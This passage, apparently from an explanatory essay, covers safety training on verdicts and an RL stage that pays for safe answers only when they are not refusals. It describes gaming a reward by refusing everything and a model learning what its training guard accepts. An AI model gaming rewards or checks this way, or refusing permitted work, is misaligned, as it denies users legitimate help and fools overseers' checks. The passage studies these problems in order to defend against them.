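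According to the formula for ideal training, if the reward is 1 for every output that passes, training raises the probability of all of them by the same factor, including any that pass by mistake. When *c* is unsafe but passes, its probability approaches 0.4, just as it does with checking and retrying. Training on verdicts reduces the number of attempts needed, but by itself it can't make the accepted outputs any safer than the check does.

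Zhang and colleagues use verdicts differently, to teach the model why an output is unsafe. The model writes eight answers to each request, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, judges them against a list of dangers and explains its reasoning. For harmful requests, the researchers keep one safe and one unsafe answer so that the model has to learn the difference. The model then trains on about 6,000 of these judgements, and this stage includes no training on giving safe answers.

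They report that this alone made the models' own answers safer, even against types of jailbreak absent from the training data. A second stage uses reinforcement learning, with a guard model's verdicts as the reward. On a harmless request, the model earns the reward only if its answer is safe and isn't a refusal. Without that condition, a model could earn every reward by refusing every request, just as a check could block every unsafe output by rejecting all outputs.

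A model trained this way can catch some of its own mistakes before a check runs. It can't replace the check, because its judgement and its answer come from the same weights, and a prompt that corrupts one may corrupt the other. Reusing the training guard at run time creates a similar problem, since the model has learned what that guard accepts. A different check at run time, or an exact rule where one exists, would be more likely to catch the mistakes that remain after training.
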